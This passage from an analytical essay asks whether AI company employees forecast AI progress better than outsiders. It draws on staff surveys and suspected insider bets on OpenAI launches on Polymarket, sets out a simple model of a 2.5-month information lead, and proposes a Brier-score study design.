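In every group, the median respondent expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term. Differences between groups were small compared with differences within them.

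The companies' leaders say something very different in public. Karger and colleagues quote Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Sam Altman's prediction that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear. A leader who says what "could" happen may privately hold the same central forecast as the staff. Leaders may also know more than their employees, or gain more from dramatic predictions. Karger and colleagues' survey can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a chief executive's public statements are a poor guide to what the typical AI company employee expects.

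### Bets before OpenAI's launches

Some insiders may have bet on what they knew. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in early 2026. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell how much the information was worth.

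Polymarket's trades are public, although the traders are anonymous. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, examined bets on OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades. These bets were on the launch dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Altman would keep his job. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board fired Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

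The Information reported a similar case in December 2025. Four accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, and GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th.

None of this proves that the traders were insiders. A new account that bets heavily and wins looks the same whether its owner works at OpenAI, has a friend there, noticed a clue on a website or got lucky. Software can also copy suspicious trades, so several accounts may reflect one person's knowledge.

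The prices traders paid are more informative than their profits. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes one new account that bet $40,000 on the browser launching before the end of the month and made $7,000. Ignoring fees, the trader paid about $40,000 for contracts that paid out $47,000, or 85 cents on the dollar, so the price already implied an 85% chance of a launch. Even if the trader knew for certain, that knowledge added only log₂(1 / 0.85), or 0.23 bits, to what the price implied. However, earlier insiders may have pushed the price up to 85%, in which case it already reflected most of the inside information.

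Inside information can give a much larger advantage than it did in the browser case, where outsiders could follow months of rumours. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes an account that began betting on an American strike against Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance. Someone who knew the strike was coming would have had an advantage of about 2.6 bits over the market, because outsiders could hardly have foreseen a surprise attack.

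Mitts and Ofir also searched for suspicious trading across more than 93,000 Polymarket markets over two years. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on five signs, including bet size, timing and profitability. In the 210,718 pairings they flagged, the accounts won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But because profitability was one of the signs, the high win rate partly reflects how they chose the pairings. They acknowledge that some of the flagged trades may be coincidences, or parts of larger strategies that lost money elsewhere.

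Most good traders on prediction markets are probably not insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 54,000 accounts (3%) were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The study identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly using private information. These figures cover every subject on the site, not just AI, but they suggest that people can forecast well from public evidence.

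American prosecutors have brought one insider trading case against an employee of an AI developer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (May 2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused a Google engineer of using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket. His lawyers asked a court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The case doesn't concern AI models. Prosecutors allege that he looked up unpublished data in an internal tool and then bet on what it showed, which would not have required him to forecast anything.

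The same applies to most of the OpenAI bets. A company decides its own launch dates, so an employee who knows the decision is reporting a plan rather than forecasting. The trades suggest that inside access helps people predict events hours or days ahead, on questions the company has nearly settled. They aren't evidence about whether the same employee could predict how capable next year's models will be.

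### Two and a half months of foresight

Shlegeris guesses that what he would learn by working at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as knowing now what he will know as an outsider in about 2.5 months. The median answer from lab employees he asked was similar, though nobody has done a proper survey.

Shlegeris's estimate measures how useful the information is for making AI go well, which isn't the same as how accurate it makes a forecast. He is also unusually well informed already, since he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours, so a job at a lab would be worth more than two and a half months to someone who only reads the news.

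Buck and Anders consider three kinds of private information. They think the most important is how labs train models to behave safely, much of which never becomes public. They rank early knowledge of what models can do second. OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for a time, and it kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. They rank technical methods last because rivals soon find or publish the same ideas. For example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before Google DeepMind published the result.

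Inside information can suggest slower progress than outsiders expect. Shlegeris thinks that OpenAI's staff learned well before others that just doing more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not produce enormous gains. Outsiders who expected such gains would have stayed too optimistic for longer.

Insiders have been surprised too. The people who built ChatGPT did not foresee its popularity, and V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American labs. Working at OpenAI gives someone little inside knowledge of DeepSeek, and large labs keep some projects secret from most of their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that joining a lab as a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what a researcher like him knows and what the chief executive knows.

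A simple model shows what a lead of 2.5 months would mean for forecasts of different lengths. Suppose that AI progress wanders unpredictably around its trend, so that the typical forecasting error grows with the square root of the forecast range *T*. If an insider effectively sees 2.5 months ahead, the insider's typical error, as a share of an outsider's, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T-2.5}{T}}$$

| Forecast range | Reduction in typical error from access |
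|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 5% |
| 4 years | 3% |

On these assumptions, access greatly improves a forecast for next quarter but barely improves one for 2030. A modest bias could easily cancel an 11% gain. Something like this may have happened to Amodei. His forecast about code looked only three to six months ahead, where access should have helped, but it still missed by months.

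The model understates the value of some secrets. A new method such as the one behind o1 can change the trend for years, and someone who knew about it in 2023 had an advantage on long-range questions that a 2.5-month lead doesn't capture. The model also treats every month as equally informative. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in 2.5 months, but if it doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 1.8.

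Buck and Anders expect insiders' lead over outsiders to shrink in the near future, because competition pushes labs to release models soon after finishing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after starting to use the model internally. But if AI speeds up one lab's research and that lab pulls well ahead, it will have less reason to release its best models. Its staff could then know far more than anyone else, when outsiders most need to know what is coming.

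### How to measure the value of access

Lab staff differ from the public in expertise, enthusiasm and financial interest, as well as in access to the lab's models. Staff at rival labs are a better comparison group because they share most of those traits but can't see the models in question. An organiser could put the same questions about every lab to employees of several labs and to skilled outsiders.

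Suppose OpenAI's staff average a Brier score of 0.14 on questions about OpenAI and 0.20 on matching questions about Anthropic, while outsiders score 0.19 on the OpenAI questions and 0.20 on the Anthropic ones. The staff do 0.06 better on their own company, but outsiders also do 0.01 better on the OpenAI questions, so those questions are slightly easier. Subtracting that 0.01 leaves a gain from access of 0.05. The organiser would repeat the calculation with the companies reversed, in case OpenAI's staff were simply more interested in their own products.

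The same answers would also reveal any bias. If employees predicted their own lab's successes with an average probability of 70% but only 55% of those predictions came true, while their forecasts about rivals were well calibrated, the likely cause would be loyalty or self-interest. Comparing forecasts made three months, one year and three years ahead would show how quickly the insiders' advantage fades.

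The most useful questions for comparing insiders with outsiders are about test results, errors and customers' behaviour, because a lab can't simply decide the answers. Launch dates and safety ratings, which a lab can decide, should be scored separately. Staff would give their forecasts to an outside judge, who would keep them sealed until each outcome was known, so that labs couldn't use them to impress investors and traders couldn't act on them. The lab would also have to let staff take part, because a prize for accuracy might count as using confidential information for personal gain, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

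The number of questions matters more than the number of employees. If *d* is the true average difference in Brier scores and *s* is how much that difference typically varies from one question to the next, an organiser who wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level needs about

$$n = 7.84\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

independent questions. With *s* at 0.15, a gain of 0.05 would take about 71 questions, and a gain of 0.02 would take 441. An expert panel that asks several questions a month could reach the smaller number within two years or so, if enough of its questions concerned individual labs and came due soon.
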